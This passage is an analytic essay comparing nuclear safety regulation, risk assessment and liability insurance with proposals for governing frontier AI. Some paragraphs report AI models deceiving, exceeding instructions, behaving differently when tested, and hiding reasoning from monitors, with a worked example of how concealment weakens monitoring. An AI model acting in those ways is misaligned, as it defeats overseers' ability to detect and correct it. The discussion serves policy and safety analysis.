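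Inspectors can still miss a large fault. In 2001 the NRC asked operators of certain reactors to check by the end of the year for cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in 2002. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant but accepted a compromise date in February. Workers then discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving a stainless lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the cooling water. In 2000 an inspector at the site had seen a report of acid deposits but had not recognised their significance.

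The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to wait largely because they wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's chairman rejected that conclusion. The decision looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time, because nobody knew about the hole when the staff agreed to the delay. But Congress had separated the regulator from the promoter for decisions of this kind, and the cost of an early shutdown still weighed heavily.

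### The British way of proving it

In the United States, the regulator writes detailed rules, and an operator that meets them can normally assume that its plant is safe enough. British law makes the operator do more of the work of showing that its plant is safe. The nuclear site licence has 36 fairly short standard conditions, and the operator must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation then assesses the argument. The operator must also reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means making improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

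This matters when a design contains something the rule-writers did not foresee. In 2009, British regulators objected that the computer systems in a French-designed reactor were too closely connected, so that a fault in the ordinary controls might affect the safety systems. The designers had to show that the arrangement was acceptable, so the regulators did not need to cite a rule against it. The designers eventually added a backup that used no software.

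A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe. A competent reading would have exposed the fire hazard. Nuclear regulators employ specialists to read safety cases. Without them, the British system would be weaker than the American one, where even a poor inspector can check a plant against a rule.

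In practice, the British and American systems are more alike than this suggests. British regulators publish long guidance on what they expect, and American engineers use plenty of judgement. In both countries, the burden of showing that a plant is safe falls on the operator.

### Putting a number on it

A list of accidents does not show how likely they are, so in 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find out. His team produced the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants, which calculates the frequency of accidents from the failure rates of a plant's parts and operators. The analyst draws a diagram that starts with a problem, such as a power cut, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. To calculate the chance that a safeguard fails, the analyst uses a second diagram, which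 traces the failure to pumps, switches and human mistakes.

Take an invented plant that loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 1 time in 50, and if both fail, the staff do not restore power in time on 1 occasion in 10. The expected frequency of core damage is then

0.05 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.000002,

or 2 in a million a year. Multiplying the two generator figures assumes that one generator's failure has nothing to do with the other's. Suppose instead that they stand in the same basement, and that in 1 power cut in 200 a flood or some other shared cause disables both.

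| Arrangement | Chance that all generators fail | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators that fail independently | 0.0004 | 2 |
| Two generators with a shared cause of failure | 0.0054 | 27 |
| The same, but each generator half as likely to fail on its own | 0.0051 | 25.5 |
| The same shared cause, but three generators | 0.0050 | 25 |

The shared cause raises the risk more than thirteenfold. Buying better generators, or adding a third in the same basement, hardly helps. Moving one of the original generators uphill could remove nearly all of the added risk. The plant's generators meet the single-failure criterion in every row.

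Even 27 per million may be too low, because a flood that disables the generators might also block the roads and prevent repairs. If recovery then fails half the time instead of 1 time in 10, the total rises to about 127 per million. Flooding did disable generators at Fukushima. The arithmetic is easy once an analyst has thought of the flood and estimated how often it comes, but records of rare floods are short, and leaving the flood out makes the plant look safer than it is.

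Rasmussen's team examined two reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The NRC published the team's Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. Newspapers reported the comparison, and it hurt the study's reputation. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized many parts of the study, including its treatment of failures with a shared cause. A panel of the American Physical Society found that an early draft had underestimated cancers from long-term contamination.

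The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more, but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

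The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. It involved a small leak and human error, which Rasmussen's team had found contributed more to the danger than the giant pipe breaks that had preoccupied the AEC. PRA gained respect as a way of finding a plant's weak points, though this did not establish whether its estimates of total risk were right.

Operating experience provides a rough check on the study's totals. Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's estimate. If Fukushima's three reactors count as one accident, the rate is about one per 7,000. The reactors differed too much from the two American plants for this to refute Rasmussen's estimate, but it gives little reason to think the estimate was too high.

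In 1986 the NRC published safety goals, which stated how much risk the public should have to accept. For a person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit came to 1 in 2 million a year. A second goal applied the same 0.1% to cancer deaths within ten miles. The benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, came from later work on applying the goals, and the commissioners endorsed it in 1990. That is 100 per million, so the invented plant with the shared basement would pass under the estimate of 27 per million and fail under the estimate of 127, which differ only in a guess about the roads.

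The goals guide the NRC's decisions about its rules, but a plant does not lose its licence simply for missing a goal. The agency also uses PRA to grade inspection findings. Under the 2000 system, the NRC rated a fault red if it added more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of core damage, and green if it added less than 1 in a million. PRA supplements the design-basis accidents and defence in depth, which remain in force partly because nobody trusts PRA's numbers enough to rely on them alone.

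### Safety cases for AI

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, argued in The Atlantic that AI companies need the kind of protection found in nuclear plants and busy airports. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. The words quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", describe how a company should work, although the headline presents his argument as a call for regulation. They amount to defence in depth, which OpenAI could adopt without a regulator requiring it.

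Licensing would go further, because it would reverse the burden of proof. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One proposal it describes is "affirmative safety", which would require developers to demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below limits fixed in advance. A safety case is the obvious way to demonstrate this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves and that governments could also require them.

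OpenAI has started with self-regulation. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of nuclear power will be hard. Some of the guidelines are quite specific. They recommend records of the model's actions that nobody can alter, repeated attempts to break out of the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the model trains) and live monitoring, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

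Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. This closely resembles a technical specification, such as the 72-hour limit for repairing a generator, but a utility needs the NRC's permission to change that limit, while OpenAI can rewrite its guidelines whenever it likes. The managers also work for the company that loses money when a run stops, and at Davis-Besse financial concerns seem to have influenced even an outside regulator.

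Managers do sometimes refuse, however. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the company's tests showed that the model deceived more than the previous version and tended to exceed its instructions. The blogger thezvi welcomed the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and thought that the training guidelines, if OpenAI fully implemented them, would be far better than current practice, though perhaps not enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

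In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a law based on five principles, which include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies. Developers would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and the government could block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This amounts to licensing, or at least a power to refuse. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar think the proposal is too weak and want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

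OpenAI's position is less clear. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asks Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. But in a separate proposal for international standards, OpenAI stresses that these would not automatically create licensing or compulsory review before release, as NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Most products are subject to mandatory rules but don't need prior approval. A regulator then acts after a company has broken a rule, when irreversible harm may already be done. American legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, although the Democrats' election victories might change that.

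The timing of an approval matters as much as who gives it. As with the AEC's two steps, approval before training may come too early and approval before release may come too late, especially if a model escapes during training or causes harm inside the company. A partial solution, based on Vogtle, is for a regulator to approve a training run together with a list of tests and the results that would prevent release, so that neither side could change the requirements afterwards. But Southern knew in detail what it was building. An AI regulator would have to add tests as new abilities appeared, and developers would reasonably complain that the conditions had changed.

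### What to do without failure rates

Critics of the nuclear comparison raise a more basic objection, that no one can list an AI model's parts and say how often each one fails, and that AI has no agreed safety limits. Engineers have recorded thousands of generator starts, and the next generator will behave much like the last, but a new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody predicted. Hatz finds that researchers commonly mention AI's "black box" nature and the possible ambiguity of its safety goals as obstacles.

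Nuclear licensing did not begin with failure rates either. The AEC and the NRC had licensed most of America's reactors before the safety goals existed, using design-basis accidents, the single-failure criterion and cautious assumptions. A regulator therefore need not wait for a PRA. But this answers only part of the objection, because the AEC's engineers knew which pipes could break and roughly how hot a fuel tube could get before it failed. There is no comparable list of the ways an AI model might go wrong, and no equivalent of the 2,200°F limit for fuel tubes.

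Software inside nuclear plants is a closer precedent for AI. Programs do not wear out like pumps, and a mistake in one copy is present in every copy. British regulators therefore limit how reliable an operator may claim its software to be. Their guidance has generally treated 1 failure in 10,000 demands as about the best an operator can claim for a computer-based safety system, however good the test results. An operator that needs better has to add a backup of a different kind. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a model will sometimes misbehave, reject any claim that it almost never does, and require other safeguards where more reliability is needed.

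Developers can also measure failure rates directly, because running a model is cheap. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 independent trials would all succeed only 5% of the time, so a run with no failures is decent evidence that the rate is lower. No utility could start a generator 30,000 times to gather the same evidence. But the trials have to resemble real use, and Robinson warns that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently outside them. Generator tests don't have this problem. Developers also need to state the rate in a sensible unit, since a model that fails in 1 task in 10,000 and performs 10 million tasks a day fails 1,000 times a day.

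The generator arithmetic also applies to AI safeguards. OpenAI describes its own precautions as defence in depth, with monitoring and sandboxes among the layers. If a model attempts something forbidden in 1 difficult task in 50, and a monitoring program misses 1 attempt in 50, both safeguards fail in 1 task in 2,500, provided that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's behaviour. But the monitor relies partly on the reasoning that the model writes down. If the model conceals a quarter of its forbidden attempts, and the monitor misses all of those, the figure becomes about 1 in 190. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI takes the dependence seriously enough to advise against giving a model's reasoning to the programs that grade it, in case the model learns to hide it. Blocking the model's internet access is a more independent safeguard, because it works the same way whether or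 not the model is honest.

Agreed limits are partly a political matter. The NRC's commissioners chose 0.1% as the right share of other risks after years of argument, rather than deriving it from a calculation. A legislature could choose a limit for AI too, but somebody would then have to measure whether a model was within it. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies prove their safeguards before crossing set levels of capability, and suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the published values, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

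Even a perfect measure of capability would only show when stronger safeguards were needed, as a reactor's size does. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic, in its published sketches of AI safety cases, hopes that a case can ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but the Reactor Safety Study is a warning against licensing anyone based on that number. For now, a regulator would do better to begin with conditions an inspector can check, such as training without live internet access, tamper-proof records and a working automatic pause, and to require the developer to ask permission before changing them.

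## Liability and insurance: who pays for an accident

Licensing lowers the chance of an accident but does not compensate the victims if one happens. When Congress let private companies into nuclear power in 1954, nobody had settled who would pay them. In March 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of the worst harm a power reactor accident could do to people nearby. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that if half of the core's fission products escaped, the accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. They thought this extremely unlikely, but they had no records of large reactors from which to calculate the probability.

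American insurers were willing to cover $60 million. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues note in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a study for the NRC, that insurers had never offered any other industry more than $15 million. But $60 million was less than 1% of the damage estimated in WASH-740, and a utility or reactor manufacturer could have lost everything it owned paying for the rest. Equipment suppliers and power companies told Congress that they would probably stay out of the business without some limit on liability.

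In September 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. A utility had to buy all the insurance it could get, and the government would pay the next $500 million. The cap was 8% of the damage estimated in WASH-740.

### Where the money comes from now

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's $500 million with the industry's money. It required the owner of every large reactor to promise to pay up to $5 million after an accident at any of them. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, these promises totaled $400 million and private insurance had grown to $160 million. Together they matched the old limit of $560 million, so the government's share fell to zero. Congress raised the promised amount to $63 million per reactor in 1988, and later increases have followed inflation. The table lists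 the amounts from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Source of money | Who pays | Most it provides after one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy for the site | Insurance companies, in return for a yearly premium | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of 95 reactors, $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners, another 5% | $0.8 billion |
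| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | No fixed sum |

The payments into the pool are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. A company with 20 reactors would then owe up to $3.3 billion, even if it had nothing to do with the accident. To keep such bills from ruining healthy companies, the law limits the payments to $24.7 million a year for each reactor. At that rate the full sum would take more than six years to arrive, so some victims might have to wait.

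Congress has promised to deal with damage above the cap, and in 1988 it set the aim of "full and prompt compensation", but it has not said how it would achieve this. If a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the president must send Congress a compensation plan that suggests sources of money. Nobody has set money aside for such a plan, and a future Congress could vote less than the victims need. Payments also stop at 15% of the limit until the court approves their distribution, so that the first claimants do not use up money needed for people who fall ill years later.

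The authority to cover new reactors expires periodically, which gives Congress a chance to reconsider the terms. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports that the NRC recommended an extension of only ten years in 2021, mainly because companies were starting to build new kinds of reactor. Congress instead extended the Act by 40 years in 2024, to the end of 2065.

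That leaves a gap in coverage for small reactors. A reactor of less than 100 megawatts does not join the pool, and its owner needs at most $74 million of insurance. The government pays for damage beyond that, up to a total of $560 million, the limit Congress set in 1957. If the limit had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $5 billion by 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service, a proposed plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each could come under these terms, with a single policy for all six.

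### What a victim has to prove

Victims of a reactor accident do not have to find out whether the operator, the designer, or a company that made or serviced a part was at fault. Under the rule known as channelling, liability or its cost falls on the operator, whoever was at fault. In the United States, a victim may still sue a supplier, but the operator's cover pays the claim. At Three Mile Island, that cover protected every company that had designed, supplied or maintained the plant. Channelling avoids years of argument between defendants and lets insurers put all their capacity behind one policy. Its drawback is that suppliers face less financial risk if they sell faulty parts.

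Channelling does not reassure all lenders. Japan agreed in March 2026 to help finance a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but the details stalled because Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown. American officials told them they would not be, but nobody had put this in writing in legal terms, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reproduces a Financial Times report. The protection covers anyone who may be legally liable, so in theory the lenders had little to worry about below the cap.

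In 1966 Congress also made operators give up their usual defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a large radioactive release that the regulator judges has done or will probably do substantial damage outside the plant. Victims then have to show only their injury, what it cost them and that the release caused it, not that anybody was careless. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify, and it has never declared such an occurrence.

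In other cases carelessness can still matter, and courts disagree about how careful a company must be. Most have held that staying within federal radiation limits is enough. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, instead allowed two sisters exposed to radioactive material stored at a site in Missouri to rely on the state's ordinary negligence law. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). A company in some states may therefore be held liable even if it followed every federal rule.

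The hardest thing to prove is that radiation caused a particular illness. Suppose that 40 in every 100 people in a city of 100,000 will get cancer anyway, and that an accident raises this to 41. The accident has then caused 1,000 cancers, but each patient can show only a 1 in 41 chance, about 2.4%, that it caused theirs. Courts normally require more than 50%, so the operator could owe nothing for any of the 1,000.

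Congress had a presidential commission study this problem. In 1990 the commission concluded that many deserving claims would fail under existing law. It considered paying a little to everyone exposed, but this would overpay people who stayed healthy and underpay those who became ill. Paying every cancer patient in full would charge the industry for cancers it had not caused. Another option was to pay part of the damages where the evidence was too weak for a full award. Congress held hearings on the report but did not change the law.

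### Limits in Europe, and none in Japan

Many other countries follow either the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers mostly western European states, or the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all countries. Both conventions drew on Price-Anderson. Both make the operator liable whether or not it was careless, require it to hold insurance, and let governments cap what it owes. They go further than American law in channelling liability to the operator, which is normally the only party a victim can sue. The guaranteed sums are much smaller than in the United States. The revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, requires operators to cover at least €700 million, and the 1997 version of the Vienna Convention requires roughly $400 million. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the United States had far more private money available for an accident than any other country.

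Japan's 1961 law also makes the operator alone liable, but sets no cap. When three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, their owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was therefore liable for all the damage. It held the ¥120 billion of cover that the law required for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. Damages to the public have since passed $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the accident at more than $200 billion, apparently including the clean-up.

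TEPCO could not pay the compensation, and the government did not want it to collapse while the reactors were still in danger and victims were waiting to be paid. In 2011 the state created a fund that borrows with government backing and passes the money to TEPCO. TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities are to repay it over decades. The fund also took control of TEPCO in 2012 by buying ¥1 trillion of its shares. Because TEPCO's liability was unlimited, it still owed the full compensation, whereas a cap would have ended its obligation before the whole sum was paid.

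American law would treat a similar accident differently. The owners of all the country's reactors would have to pay into the pool three times, once for each damaged reactor, which would raise the limit to $47.8 billion, a little over half of $90 billion. If only one reactor were damaged, the limit would be $16.3 billion.

### The American record

Price-Anderson has had one serious test, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and it passed fairly easily. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not use, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder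 on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

The total bill was about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses such as lawyers. Insurers had $140 million available, so owners of other reactors paid nothing. Cleaning up the plant itself took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times as much. The NRC then began requiring owners to insure their own sites, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion. We can learn little from this about a large release, because no American accident has used up the first layer of insurance and the pool has never had to collect anything.

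Cost estimates suggest that the pool could run out. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates that operators had submitted for the worst accidents at their own plants. The economic cost outside the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. The present limit is well above the lowest estimate but less than a third of the highest.

People living near planned reactors challenged the cap in the 1970s, and a federal trial court struck it down. The Supreme Court restored it without dissent in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the limit was neither arbitrary nor irrational, because it served Congress's aim of getting private companies to build reactors. The Court also thought that victims received something in return, such as assured funds and the waived defences. But it had let the neighbours sue because it accepted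 that the plants would probably not have been finished without the Act, which means the government was giving the industry something valuable.

The value of the subsidy is hard to establish, and three estimates of it differ by a factor of nearly 40. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used insurance premiums to estimate the subsidy under the 1988 rules at around $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected their calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

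These estimates vary so much because they depend on the assumed odds of a very large accident. If an accident does $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion lies above the cap. At odds of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected uncovered damage is $8.4 million per reactor per year. At 1 in a million, it is $84,000. Nobody knows which odds are closer for the largest accidents, because there is the least evidence about them. Even a correct figure would overstate what the cap is worth to the company, because a bankrupt owner would not pay the full $100 billion even without a cap.

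### How insurance changes a company's incentives

A company with $2 billion in assets and no insurance would be judgment-proof against a $100 billion loss, because it could pay only $2 billion of the damage. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing such a loss, its own expected loss would be $0.2 million a year, compared with $10 million for society.

Compulsory insurance can narrow or widen this gap. Suppose the law requires the company to buy $16 billion of cover and caps its liability at that amount. A premium equal to the expected claims would be $1.6 million a year. Now suppose a safety improvement would halve the risk.

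| Who benefits from halving the risk | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $5 million |
| The company, without insurance | $0.1 million |
| The company, insured, if the premium falls with the risk | $0.8 million |
| The company, insured, if the premium stays the same | Nothing |

The last row is an extreme case of moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care that comes with being insured or protected from loss. Insurance helps only if the insurer notices the improvement and charges less for it. Even then, the company has less than a sixth of the incentive it should have. (The example leaves out the owner's interest in protecting the plant itself.)

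The American pool is closer to the last row than to the one above it. An owner pays the same $166 million per reactor whether the accident is at its own plant or someone else's, and gets no discount for a good safety record. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, the expected payments for an owner of one reactor are about $17,000 a year for accidents at its own reactor and about $1.6 million a year for accidents at the other 94. The pool is a weak punishment for carelessness, but it gives every owner a further reason to care how the others run their plants.

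Premiums for the $500 million site policy can vary with risk. A single insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies on behalf of about two dozen companies. In 2025 it charged an average of $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. If the only risk were a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying out the full $500 million, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $50,000. The policies also cover smaller claims, such as for releases during ordinary operation, and the pool refunds part of the premiums if losses stay low. But insurers have so little experience of large accidents that they rely on judgement and tend to charge extra when they are unsure.

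American Nuclear Insurers also sends engineers to inspect plants regularly and gives the operators its findings and recommendations, according to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Because it has no competitor, it need not worry that a rival will copy its advice or attract its customers by scrutinizing them less. Another insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. It is a mutual owned by the utilities it insures, so each shares in the others' losses. It requires its members to belong to INPO, the industry's own inspection body, whose ratings also affect premiums.

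Trout considers the insurers' inspections a success, relying mainly on a 2022 dissertation. The inspections give operators advice from insurers, who will lose money if that advice is wrong. But it is hard to tell how much they add to the work of the NRC's resident inspectors. The Davis-Besse plant, for example, had all the compulsory insurance while acid was corroding through its reactor lid.

### Making AI developers insure

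Trout proposes copying most of this arrangement for AI. It would apply to what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the money lost, by the kind of technical failure, or by whether they involved critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer alone would be liable, even if it had been careful, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

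He defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. If a developer is worth $20 billion, a legal limit of $100 billion with compulsory insurance makes more money available than unlimited liability without it. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, though it might make them do less. A cap also lets insurers know the most they can lose.

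Insurance has a further advantage if the leading developers are the ones who worry least. When competing companies disagree about the danger, the most optimistic tend to invest most and get ahead, a version of what economists call the winner's curse. Having to pay a premium every year makes these companies account for a disaster they might otherwise ignore because they do not expect it.

Trout would concentrate the cost of an accident on the model's developer, whereas Price-Anderson concentrates it on the company that runs the plant and protects the one that designed it. Trout's approach makes sense when a developer runs its model on its own computers and customers only send it requests, because the developer is then both designer and operator. It makes less sense when the developer has published the model for anyone to download. A hospital or power company could then remove the safeguards,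 connect the model to its equipment and owe nothing if an accident followed. Exclusive liability would need an exception for customers who do this, and each exception brings back the arguments over fault that channelling is meant to avoid.

Pooling losses would also be harder for AI developers. The nuclear pool reaches $15 billion because it spreads the bill over 95 reactors. Six AI developers would each have to pay $2.5 billion to match it, and $33 billion to reach $200 billion. Some technology companies could afford that, but a young, heavily indebted developer might not. But six companies that shared losses could monitor one another much more easily than the owners of 95 reactors can.

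*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) is more cautious about insurers. By then Trout had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably benefit from mandatory insurance, although he states that it did not fund the research. He argues that insurance reduces harm more than liability alone only under two conditions. First, companies must have some reason to take too little care, such as few assets, a race for customers or the hope of a government rescue. Second, the insurer must improve their care by more than moral hazard reduces it. In terms of the table above, the insurer has to match the premium to the risk or make safety a condition of cover.

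He expects insurance to bring little benefit where losses are small or where a product harms its own buyers, who can stop buying it, and more benefit against catastrophes that harm outsiders. For AI, he recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and applies only to a few major developers. He would have a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, provide the cover. He would not let developers meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer wholly owned by the company it insures, because the risk would stay with the developer. He does not expect such a market to develop unless governments create it.

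### The experience with cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and computer security, were much less hopeful in an August 2025 article. They draw on insurance against hacking, a risk that resembles AI in some ways that nuclear power does not. In both cases, the threat changes quickly, the harm spreads through software, and one flaw can affect thousands of customers in the same week.

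Cyber insurers had good reasons to make their customers safer, but for years they did not do it very well. Many relied on questionnaires that a company could fill in without anyone checking its systems. They were competing for a growing market, and an insurer that demanded expensive precautions risked losing customers to one that did not. Many insurers insisted on basic measures, such as a second login step, only after ransomware attacks caused heavy losses around 2020.

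Insurance also made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff interviewed people who respond to breaches and found that insurers often put lawyers in charge of the response. The lawyers worried about lawsuits, so they discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong. This kept evidence from the victims' lawyers and from the insurers and other companies that could have used it. By contrast, nuclear operators must report faults to the NRC.

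Trout can answer much of this, because he proposes one specialised insurer with a few customers, whereas the cyber market has many insurers with thousands of customers. A mutual that covered only major developers could afford to employ engineers and would have no rivals to undercut it. But his case then depends on getting the law's design exactly right. A general requirement to carry AI insurance, which legislators might find easier to pass, would probably produce a market more like cyber insurance. Trout himself considers a broad and shallow requirement the worse choice. Secrecy would remain a problem even with a mutual, so the law would also have to require developers to report serious faults.

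The comparison with cyber insurance is also limited, because cyber insurers had frequent claims and still priced badly for years, while nuclear insurers have had almost no large claims. Nuclear insurers have kept cover available since 1957, but the cap and the small site policy protect them from most of the losses from a disaster. We do not know whether their premiums were right, because no accident has tested them.

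### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, addresses losses that no insurer could pay. Ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that destroys the company, the courts or everyone who might sue, so Weil suggests that courts charge for this danger when a smaller accident happens. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage, and the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected value of the larger loss is $100 million, which the court would award as punitive damages on top of the $10 million in compensation.

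Making developers pay for the disasters they narrowly avoid, as well as the harm they cause, has an advantage over compulsory insurance because no regulator has to foresee the failure. A developer that understands a danger better than anyone else has a reason to remove it before it causes an accident. Under such a rule, the owners of Three Mile Island would have paid for the worse accident that nearly happened in addition to the actual one.

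*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) raises several objections. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Small accidents that resemble the feared disaster may be hard to find. Juries' estimates of the odds would also vary wildly. In the example, a jury that put the odds at 1 in 1,000 would add $1 billion in damages, and one that put them at 1 in 100,000 would add $10 million. A developer might then find it more profitable to hire good lawyers than to make its models safer.

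Since 1988, American nuclear law has instead restricted punitive damages against companies that the government has agreed to indemnify, though courts still disagree about how far the restriction extends. The restriction protects the money available for victims, since a large award to one claimant would leave less for the rest. Weil's approach would need some way to stop punitive damages from using up the compensation fund, and it would not help if the first accident were the catastrophe.

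### A government backstop for AI

Trout would instead have the government insure developers against losses too large for private insurers, and charge them for it in advance. He argues that the state already bears this risk, because it will probably step in if a major industry collapses or a disaster leaves many victims without help, as Japan did with TEPCO. Since the government cannot credibly refuse to step in, it may as well collect a fee that gives developers a reason to be careful.

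In the early years of Price-Anderson, the government charged each plant a fee based on its maximum power, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a reactor of the same size. That makes it a poor model for charging AI developers. Trout wants fees that depend on risk. Before each training run, a developer would pay a fee based on effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in the software. A regular survey of experts would set the scale of the fees.

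The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each expert gives an opinion and predicts what the others will answer. The organisers pay more for answers that are more common than the experts predicted. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so an honest answer has the best chance of beating the predictions, as long as most other experts also answer honestly. Developers would want to report low risks to reduce their fees, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Part of the revenue would pay for safety research.

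The method could collect knowledge that developers would not give an inspector, without requiring anyone to reveal secret details of a model. But it can only collect existing opinions, so if most experts share the same mistake, it will reward them for it. Trout concedes that the method needs more testing. His fee also partly resembles the one he criticises, because it depends on the amount of computation, the closest AI equivalent of a reactor's power output. Two developers that used the same amount would pay the same unless the survey showed which was more careful.

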